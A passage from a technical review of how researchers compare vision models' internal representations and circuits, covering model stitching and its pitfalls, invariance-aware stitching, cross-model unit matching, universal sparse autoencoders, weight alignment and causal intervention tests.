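The colour network might still have carried some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain coloured images without digits and joined it to one trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the connecting layer only on the plain images, with one colour for each digit class. The joined network was 100% accurate at every cut, although the later layers of the digit network received no information about shape. The digit network's accuracy on its own task was 99.0%.

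The same thing can happen in the colour-and-shape example. Suppose A's middle layer holds only colour, and the training set contains only red circles and blue squares. The connecting layer can then turn "red" into B's usual activations for a circle and "blue" into those for a square. The swap succeeds on these images, but it would fail if the set also included red squares and blue circles.

Smith and colleagues went further and replaced the early layers with random noise. For each ImageNet class, they created a random vector and scattered points around it, then joined these points to the later layers of a ResNet-50. Accuracy was below 5% at the two shallowest of six cuts, 97% at the third, and 100% at the deeper ones. The original network's accuracy on real photographs was 76%. They also joined a digit network to itself and trained the connecting layer to shift every label by one, so that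 a 7 became an 8. This worked too, especially at deep cuts.

They argue that the connecting layer only needs well-separated groups, which it can assign to whatever groups the later layers take as input. When they added more noise around each random vector, the groups overlapped more and accuracy fell. Good performance may therefore show only that both models separate the classes, which is little evidence of how either does so.

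This objection applies most directly to the task loss. Final-feature matching has to reproduce B's final representation of each image, including differences between images of the same class. For DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, Mai and colleagues also trained connecting layers without labels on 1.1 million general images. At layer 22, linear probes on these joined models scored 53.8% and 50.0% on the satellite images, about the same as the 54.7% and 50.8% they scored when the connecting layers were trained on satellite images. A connecting layer that only matched up the 62 satellite categories would not have carried over like this. But the cut was only two layers before the end, so the test does not show whether earlier layers contain the same information.

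### Swaps between layers that do not correspond

If stitching measured shared steps, a layer should fit best at a similar point in the other network. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested this with 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They joined every layer of each network to every layer of the others, adjusting the resolution where necessary.

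A layer of A worked well with almost any layer at the same or an earlier relative depth in B, although the researchers had expected it to fit only a few layers at a similar depth. For example, output from late in A could go into the beginning of B, which would then process the image again. But output from an early layer could not replace that of a much later one.

A late layer already separates the classes, so the connecting layer may only need to pass this information on. Or it may produce unusual activations that happen to lead to the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues compared the connecting layer's output with the activations that B normally receives. The differences were usually larger after task-loss training than after layer matching, but by less than the researchers had predicted, so the test was inconclusive.

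Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for unusual activations. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small ViTs on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish its normal activations from those that unrelated images produce. When the connecting layer was trained on task loss, the detector could usually separate that layer's output from normal activations almost perfectly, even though the joined networks were mostly accurate. When layer matching gave high accuracy, the connecting layer's output looked normal.

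A successful swap can mislead even within a single network. Balogh and Jelasity joined layers of one network to each other and tested whether each layer matched itself better than it matched any other layer. With the task loss, layers matched themselves best in only 64% of cases for the ResNets and 24% for the ViTs, whereas CKA and layer matching were right every time. Some connecting layers initially passed the activations through unchanged, but training still moved them towards producing unusual activations. Csiszárik and colleagues had earlier joined a network to itself and trained the connecting layer to lower the CKA between its output and the original activations. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed.

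Matching layers between retrained copies by task loss found the corresponding layer in 35% of cases for the ResNets and 10% for the ViTs. Guessing among the twelve ViT blocks would be right 8% of the time. Matching by CKA was right in 96% of cases for the ResNets but only 35% for the ViTs. High accuracy after a swap therefore cannot show that two layers perform the same stage of processing, especially in ViTs.

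Balogh and Jelasity argue that the task loss can still provide evidence of dissimilarity, because if a swap fails despite this freedom, there must be a real obstacle. The results for DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 weaken this argument. Training with the task loss gave 25.1% even though a good solution existed, and starting from layer matching did not solve the problem. A failed swap is evidence of dissimilarity only if other ways of training the connecting layer fail too.

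### Why swaps must work in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, explain more precisely what a swap measures. Usable information is the information that a predictor of limited power can extract. For example, a photograph contains all the information about which animal it shows, but a linear classifier can extract very little of it directly from the pixels.

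They prove that stitching measures how much usable information about the task B's layer has beyond what A's layer can supply. For a given kind of connecting layer, this missing information is

max(0, lowest loss of the joined model − loss of B)

A gap of zero means that A's layer supplies everything B's later layers use for the task. It does not show that B's layer could do the same for A. For example, a deep layer may have discarded the background colour that an early layer still contains, so only the early layer could serve a task that depends on this colour.

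Almudévar and Ortega therefore divide the joined model's accuracy by B's original accuracy, do the same in the other direction, and take the lower value. If one swap keeps 95% of the original accuracy and the other keeps 60%, the score is 0.6. Among 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained networks, the two directions often gave very different results. The experiments joined CNNs only to CNNs and fully connected networks only to each other, and included no transformers.

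The asymmetry also appears in large ViTs. Mai and colleagues joined CLIP's image network to DINOv2 at layer 22. With the early layers from DINOv2, the joined model reached 71.9%, better than either self-stitch control. With the early layers from CLIP, it reached only 64.0%, compared with 69.9% for the DINOv2 control, so testing only the first combination would have missed the difference.

Usable information may also explain why Hernandez and colleagues could feed late layers into early ones but not the reverse. A linear connecting layer can use the class information in a late layer. An early layer may contain just as much class information, but that information needs nonlinear processing before it is usable, which a linear layer cannot provide.

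The result also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations are interchangeable for a detailed task, they are also interchangeable for any coarser version of it. In their tests on CIFAR-100, scores were consistently higher for its 20 broad categories than for its 100 classes. Two layers that are interchangeable for reconstructing the image, the most detailed possible task, are interchangeable for every task that depends only on the image. Two layers that both support classification, however, may differ in all the other information they carry. In the experiments, swaps between very similar representations nearly always succeeded, as the bound on stitching error in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) would suggest, but successful swaps were also common between dissimilar representations.

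### Testing what the models ignore

Swaps can succeed in both directions even when the two models rely on different cues. If every circle is red and every square is blue, a connecting layer can translate colour into shape and shape into colour. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg address this in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* by also testing whether the models ignore the same differences between images.

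Their test relies on identically represented inputs, which are images that differ in their pixels but give nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. To make one, the researchers start with random noise and adjust its pixels until A's representation of the new image x′ is very close to its representation of a photograph x:

‖R_A(x′) − R_A(x)‖ / ‖R_A(x)‖ ≤ ρ

where ρ is a small tolerance. The new image may look nothing like the photograph to a person or to another network. The test then has three steps:

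1. Replace every training photograph with an image that A represents in nearly the same way.
2. Train the connecting layer on these images, with B's own response to each image as the target.
3. Test the joined model on ordinary photographs.

If B is insensitive to the same differences as A, it responds to x′ much as it would to x, and the connecting layer learns the right mapping. Otherwise, the target is wrong for the original photograph. In the example where A's middle layer holds only colour, the replacement for a red circle could be a red square, which B would classify as "square". The connecting layer would then receive the same input for circles and squares but have to produce different outputs, so it could no longer use colour as a substitute for shape.

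Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. B was an ordinary classifier. A was either B itself, a retrained copy, a network trained with SimCLR, or a network that had learned to read the class from a coloured pixel added to each image. The last network did hardly better than chance on images without the pixel. They measured how closely the joined model's class probabilities matched B's.

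Ordinary stitching gave close agreement at deep cuts for all four choices of A, including the pixel network. This happened both with layer matching and with targets based on B's output, so avoiding the task loss is not enough to prevent misleading agreement. In the new test, agreement was highest for B itself, followed by the retrained copy, the SimCLR network and the pixel network, where it soon dropped to chance.

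The researchers also checked whether the artificial images caused the poor results. When the targets were the original photographs' labels instead of B's responses, the artificial images worked about as well as ordinary ones. The artificial images had therefore preserved what A's layer represents, and the results were poor because B responded differently to them.

In another experiment, the connecting layer was trained on images with coloured pixels that neither A nor B had seen in training. Ordinary stitching used these pixels to improve agreement, so the connecting layer had learned this cue itself. When the inputs were represented identically, the effect was much smaller and often nearly disappeared. It was harder to remove in a small ViT. Layer matching removed it most effectively there, but also tended to give less agreement overall.

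### Robust and ordinary networks

The method changes an earlier conclusion about robust networks, which are trained on images altered slightly to cause as many errors as possible (adversarial training). Balogh and Jelasity reported in 2023 that robust and ordinary networks can exchange layers successfully, which suggested that they process images alike.

Athanasiadis and colleagues joined robust and ordinary ResNet-18 networks in every combination. On unaltered photographs, ordinary stitching again suggested that all the combinations were similar. With the new test, they found much clearer differences between robust and ordinary networks. Two robust networks that differed only in their starting weights matched more closely than any other pair, including two ordinary networks that differed only in their starting weights. They found the same pattern in a VGG network and in ViTs.

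Even retrained copies of an ordinary network partly fail the test, because each copy learns to ignore some differences that the other does not. Any comparison of architectures, such as a CNN with a ViT, therefore also needs retrained copies as a reference.

Model metamers are more direct evidence that networks have invariances of their own. A metamer is an artificial stimulus that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at some stage of a model, so an identically represented input is a metamer for the layer used to make it. In 2023, Feather and colleagues used metamers to compare the invariances of neural networks with those of people (*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*). Athanasiadis and colleagues cite this work and a 2022 study by Nanda and colleagues for the finding that ordinary networks develop peculiar invariances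 and that adversarial training reduces them.

Comparing metamers requires no connecting layer, so a mismatch cannot be caused by a poorly trained layer or one that has learned a shortcut. A researcher makes an image that model A represents like a photograph of a dog, then checks whether model B also represents it like that photograph. If B does not, the two images differ in a way that affects B but not A. But two models could be unaffected by the same differences and still represent the remaining information in incompatible ways, so comparing metamers cannot replace a swap.

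Metamers made from noise are also very different from the images models normally process. Two networks might process every ordinary photograph the same way and diverge only on these artificial images. Robust pairs still succeed on them, so such images do not make every comparison fail, but it remains unclear how much the differences between ordinary networks matter for photographs.

### What a successful two-way test would establish

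If a CNN and a ViT passed the invariance-aware test in both directions at several depths, then for the images and task tested, each model's layers would contain the information the other's later layers need, in a form that a simple connecting layer can convert. Both models would also ignore largely the same differences between images at each of those depths. This would be much stronger evidence of shared intermediate representations than a high CKA score or one successful swap.

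To show that the models go through the same stages in the same order, swaps between layers at clearly different stages would also have to fail. Otherwise, the result could be like that of Hernandez and colleagues, who found that a layer fitted almost anywhere earlier in the other network. Controls using self-stitching, retrained copies and untrained early layers would show how much of the agreement comes from the connecting layer or the architecture. A failed swap would be evidence of different processing only if the controls succeeded with the same training.

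Like any match between layers, even a completely successful swap would not show what the models compute between the cuts. They could use different features and circuits there, like the two ways of recognising dog heads in Olah and colleagues' example. Checking whether they do would require causal tests on individual features.

We also do not yet know whether a CNN and a ViT with similar final representations could pass the stricter test at their middle layers, which is the comparison that matters most here. Mai and colleagues joined only ViTs, and the invariance-aware experiments joined networks of the same design. Their results make it plausible that large ViTs trained with different objectives contain much of the same usable information, and show that ordinary networks differ in what they ignore.

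## Shared features and shared circuits

Comparing or swapping whole layers does not show which features and circuits two models share. To find out, researchers match individual features across models and then examine the connections between those features.

### Matching individual units

One way to match units is by how their activations vary together. Researchers show both models the same images, record each unit's activation at every position, and correlate every unit in one model with every unit in the other. The result also depends on how they choose the pairs. Suppose the correlations between three units in model A and three in model B are:

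| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If each unit in A is paired with its best match in B, A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, and the average correlation is 0.8. If no two units can share a partner, A2 is paired with B2 instead, and the average falls to 0.63. A third rule keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. This leaves A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, so only two of A's three units count as recurring.

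Li and colleagues applied the first two rules to four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet, trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). In the first layer, which has 96 units, the correlation between a unit and its best partner in another network ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some units had near-perfect counterparts and others had no real counterpart. The other convolutional layers had the same mix. On average, units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth of the five convolutional layers.

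The two rules usually agreed on units with high correlations. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces and the other only five, so the sixth must be matched with an almost unrelated unit. Both networks would then represent faces equally well, and the poor match would only reflect the different number of units they use to do it.

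Retrained copies of a model share many units but not all, so a unit without a counterpart in another architecture may also have none in a retrained copy of the same model.

### Units that recur across architectures and objectives

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extends the search to models with different designs. Five of its models process images: a supervised ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 and a ViT both trained with DINO, a masked autoencoder, and a CLIP model based on ResNet-50. Three others, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, generate images from random numbers.

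The researchers generated 1,600 images with one of these generators and fed them to the other models. They resized the activation maps to a common grid and correlated units from all layers, so a unit could match one at a different depth. Two units counted as a match if each was among the other's five most correlated units. To find features shared by several models, they kept the generator units that had a match in each of those models. They then grouped generator units that responded alike, because a model can have several units for the same thing.

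This typically left around 50 shared concepts, including object contours, the colour red and parts such as noses. *Rosetta Neurons* does not report what share of each model's units these make up, but it is probably small, since the last layer of a ResNet-50 alone has 2,048 units. However, the researchers often used images from a single ImageNet class, such as one breed of dog, which would leave out features specific to other objects.

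Matching through a generator also makes the evidence indirect. Two units that each have a correlation of 0.7 with the same generator unit could have almost no correlation with each other. Even a high correlation can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, a unit in StyleGAN-XL and one in the DINO ResNet both seemed to detect a dog's tongue, but they also responded where the tongue would normally be in a picture that didn't show one. They may have detected the surroundings in which tongues usually appear.

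### Shared units in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) followed up with much larger models in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They kept only pairs of units that were each other's best match. They compared image-generating transformers with three families of ViT: OpenCLIP, which learns from images and text; DINOv2; and Pixio, which learns to reconstruct masked images. The models had 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and 40,000 to 600,000 units in the small networks that follow each attention step.

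Larger models shared more units, but these made up a smaller fraction of the total. The number of shared units grew roughly as

R = c·N^α

where N is the average number of units in the two models, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. At these rates, 15 times as many units give about four to seven times as many matches, so the matched share falls to 26–44% of its original value. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend. The trend also disappeared when the researchers shuffled the activations so that they no longer belonged to the same parts of the same images.

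DINOv3 was an exception and showed no clear trend. Its training includes an extra constraint that keeps intermediate representations close to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suggest that this constraint changes how individual units represent features.

For comparison, pairs of small language models that differed only in their random seed shared few units under this strict rule. Those with 36,864 units shared 3,156 of them (9%), and those with 98,304 units shared 5,178 (5%). A low share therefore does not by itself indicate that two models process their inputs differently.

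Shared units also tended to be easier to interpret. The researchers gave the 20 images that most activated each unit to a language model that can read images, and asked whether the unit responded to a single visual feature. In larger vision models, the answer was yes for more of the shared units and fewer of the others.

In the OpenCLIP models, shared units appeared throughout the network, but their distribution over depth varied with model size. Matching units regardless of their depth cannot show whether two models compute their features in the same order. Checking this would require comparing the relative depths of the units in each matched pair.

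### One sparse autoencoder for several models

Matching single units across models fails if a model does not have a separate unit for each feature. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If another model has a separate unit for each of these, none of those units will correlate strongly with the InceptionV1 unit, even though both models represent all three features.

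A sparse autoencoder addresses this by looking for directions in a layer instead of units. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation vector as a sum of just a few of them. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one such dictionary for DINOv2, SigLIP (the predecessor of SigLIP 2) and a ViT classifier. Each model has its own encoder and its own set of 6,144 directions, but entry k must stand for the same feature in all three. Each training step works as follows:

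1. Pick one of the models at random and encode its activations as 6,144 numbers, keeping only the largest few and setting the rest to zero.
2. Use these numbers to reconstruct the activations of all three models, each with its own directions.
3. Add up the three reconstruction errors, and adjust the chosen model's encoder and directions to reduce the total.

If i is the chosen model, z is its list of numbers, and aⱼ and Dⱼ are the activations and directions of model j, the total error is

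L = Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − zDⱼ‖

On new images, features encoded from one model could partly reconstruct the others' activations, though each model's features reconstructed its own activations best. To see how evenly the models used each feature, the researchers counted how often it was active in each model and computed an entropy score, which is 1 if the counts are equal and 0 if only one model uses the feature. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features scored close to 1. A second group scored around 0.6. A feature used equally often by two models and never by the third would score 0.63, so many features in this group probably belong mainly to two models.

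A feature could be active on 100 image patches in each model and score 1 even if the patches were all different. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a feature was active in all three models on the same patch. These shared activations made up 27% of a feature's activations in DINOv2, 33% in the ViT classifier and 34% in SigLIP. For roughly the 100 most important features, the share was 50–80%.

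Importance here means a feature's average contribution to the reconstruction. Across all features, importance had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of shared activations. Some of this correlation is expected, because a feature that is active more often has a larger average contribution and more chances to coincide with activations in the other models. By contrast, the widely shared dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found contributed no more than other dimensions to a model's similarities.

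Training on several models at once also affects which features the autoencoder finds, because a direction that helps reconstruct all three reduces the total error most. The researchers compared the shared dictionary with dictionaries trained on each model separately, counting two directions as a match if the angle between them was below 60 degrees. Of the features in the shared dictionary, 23% had a match in the SigLIP dictionary, 26% in the DINOv2 dictionary and 38% in the ViT classifier dictionary. They conclude that joint training finds shared features that separate training can miss. Comparing two dictionaries trained separately on the same model would show how much of the mismatch is variation between training runs.

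Some features were active only in DINOv2, including lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views and the corners of box-like objects. The study covers only the final layers of three ViTs, so it shows which features the models end up with but not how they compute them.

### How different inputs can produce the same feature

Suppose two models each have a unit that detects an arch. In model A, the unit combines three detectors for short straight lines, one rising, one level and one falling:

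a = max(0, l₁ + l₂ + l₃ − 2)

In model B, it combines three detectors for short curved pieces in the same positions:

b = max(0, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 2)

Each detector outputs 1 if its pattern is present and 0 if not. A smooth arch contains three pieces that are both nearly straight and slightly curved, so it activates all six detectors, and both units output 1. An arch made of three straight segments activates only the line detectors, so A's unit outputs 1 and B's outputs 0.

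In a set of 1,000 photographs with 100 smooth arches and no angular ones, the two units have a correlation of 1. If ten of the other 900 photographs show angular arches, the correlation is still 0.95. Any of the matching rules would probably pair these units, and a shared sparse autoencoder could describe them with a single feature. But the models use different earlier features and disagree on every angular arch.

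Images designed to separate possible explanations of a unit's responses can rule some of them out. For example, Olah and colleagues showed the curve detectors in InceptionV1 artificial curves, straight lines and sharp corners, and the units did not respond strongly to the lines or corners. But two units might respond alike to every image tested and still compute their responses differently.

### Circuits in InceptionV1

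Researchers can also examine the connections directly. In InceptionV1, curve detectors mainly use input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers, so they combine both methods from the example. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one for the same orientation, and the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. The later unit therefore responds most when the early detector finds pieces of a curve at positions along that shape.

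Olah and colleagues support their account of curve detectors with seven kinds of evidence, three of which concern the circuit. The detectors' incoming weights form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves. Later units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the detectors' output as one would expect. When the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow the same procedure, the resulting units behaved much like the originals. But the researchers didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

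"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" proposes, as a deliberately speculative claim, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". It draws on cases such as curve detectors, which were found in every non-trivial vision model examined carefully. This is evidence that the feature recurs, but not that these models all detect curves with the same circuit.

Comparing circuits between models is harder when units respond to several features. If a unit that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between features. Two models could therefore have similar weights between two matched units but use them to connect different pairs of features.

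### Comparing learned weights across CNNs

In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) compared the weights of whole layers rather than tracing individual circuits. They first looked at the small spatial filters in VGG networks. In every layer after the first, the filters varied mainly along the same few simple patterns. These patterns recurred across filter sizes and datasets, even when the image labels were random.

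The networks could still differ in how each layer combines the previous layer's units. To isolate this, Guth and Ménard built networks with fixed spatial filters based on the recurring patterns, so that training determined only how units were combined. These networks reached most of the usual accuracy.

Comparing the combinations is difficult because each weight refers to a unit in the previous layer, and those units differ between networks. The researchers therefore found the rotation A that best turns one network's representation φ(x) into the other's, φ′(x). If a unit in the next layer of the first network has weights w, the equivalent unit in the second has weights

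w′ = Aw

because rotating both the weights and the representation leaves their dot product unchanged. After this alignment, the researchers measured which directions of the previous layer the weights of a whole layer emphasise. They scaled the similarity so that 0 corresponds to a random rotation of the weights and 1 to the best agreement that the limited number of units allows.

Networks that differed only in their starting weights had very similar weights after training. Networks trained on different photographs, including two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with no class in common, also had similar weights over a range of layers, but the similarity decreased with depth. This is evidence that CNNs trained on different datasets share transformations as well as representations, especially in the earlier layers.

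The labels also affected the weights. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels had similar weights up to the fifth layer, but the similarity between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels was only about 0.2. Networks that must memorise arbitrary labels therefore learn different transformations from those that classify objects, even when trained on the same photographs.

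The method cannot determine whether two networks have the same individual units. Suppose the previous layer represents colour, c, and shape, s. One network has a unit for c and another for s, while a second network has units for (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2. Both layers emphasise the same two directions equally, so the method treats their weights as identical. But once negative activations are set to zero, the first network's units detect "red" and "circle", while the second's detect "red circle" and "red square". The networks would share the overall transformation before negative activations are removed, but not the circuit. Guth and Ménard also compared only VGG-type CNNs, so their results do not show whether a ViT learns equivalent weights.

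### A causal test of shared circuits

Intervening on matched features can show whether two models use them in the same way. For a CNN and a ViT that both have a curve feature, a test could proceed as follows:

1. Match the curve feature, several earlier features and several later ones across the two models.
2. Remove the curve feature from each model on the same images, for instance by setting it to its average value.
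3. Record how much each later feature and each output changes.
4. Remove the earlier features one at a time, and record how much the curve feature changes.
5. Repeat everything with randomly chosen features of similar strength, and with retrained copies of each model.

If the models share a circuit, removing a feature they have in common should change the same later features by similar amounts in both, and that feature should depend on the same earlier features. Suppose removing the curve feature weakens the circle feature by 60% in the CNN and 55% in the ViT, but weakens the spiral feature by 50% in the CNN and only 5% in the ViT. The models would then share the curve feature and its role in detecting circles, but not its role in detecting spirals.

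Step 4 would reveal the difference between the two arch detectors, because removing the line detectors would silence the arch unit in model A but have no effect on the one in model B. A small effect can be misleading, though, if a model has several units for the same feature and the remaining ones compensate, so the test should remove all of them together.

Some of the matching studies include partial versions of this test. *Rosetta Neurons* changes the target activation of a matched unit in a generator, then searches for an input that produces the new activation. This removed the beer from a glass in one picture and the water from a fountain in another. The units were clearly related to those objects, but the search can change many other activations, so it does not isolate the effect of one unit.

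Dravid and colleagues removed units directly, but only from a language model. That model shared 2,672 of its 36,864 units with another model, and they set all the shared units to zero. This worsened its predictions much more than removing the same number of other units from the same layers. The shared units were therefore important in that model, but the experiment did not check whether they had the same effects in the other one.

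### Model Alignment Search

A more systematic method is to move information from one model into the other and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) does this in both directions. It learns a rotation for each model that puts the information relevant to a chosen behaviour into a few coordinates and all other information into the remaining ones. It then replaces the relevant coordinates in one model with the corresponding ones from the other.

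If h_A and h_B are activation vectors of equal length from models A and B, and Q_A and Q_B are the learned rotations, the new vector for model B is

h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

D selects the coordinates to transfer, so the first term keeps the rest of B's activity and the second adds the information from A. The inverse rotation turns the result back into a form that B's remaining layers can use. Both models stay frozen, and only the rotations are trained.

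In one of Grant's tasks, a model receives a series of symbols and must output the same number of symbols. Suppose model A has received seven and model B has received three. If the transfer moves the count from A to B, B should output seven. The score is the share of transfers that produce the predicted output on new examples. The method tests transfers within each model as well as between models.

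Grant's method can be a stricter test than stitching, because it can focus on information that affects behaviour in both models, while a connecting layer can use activity that has no effect on model A's own behaviour. Grant's method also needs only one rotation per model, so comparing ten models takes ten rotations, whereas stitching them in both directions takes 90 connecting layers.

Grant tested the method on recurrent networks and two-layer transformers trained on number tasks, and on versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Recurrent networks could represent numbers differently depending on their task. All of these models process sequences of symbols or text, so the experiments do not show how well the method works on vision models.

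A test could use images whose properties are known exactly, such as coloured shapes. It would insert the colour information from model A's representation of a red circle into model B's representation of a blue square. If both models represent colour in an interchangeable form, B should output "red square". The shape must remain a square to rule out a transfer that copies A's whole answer.
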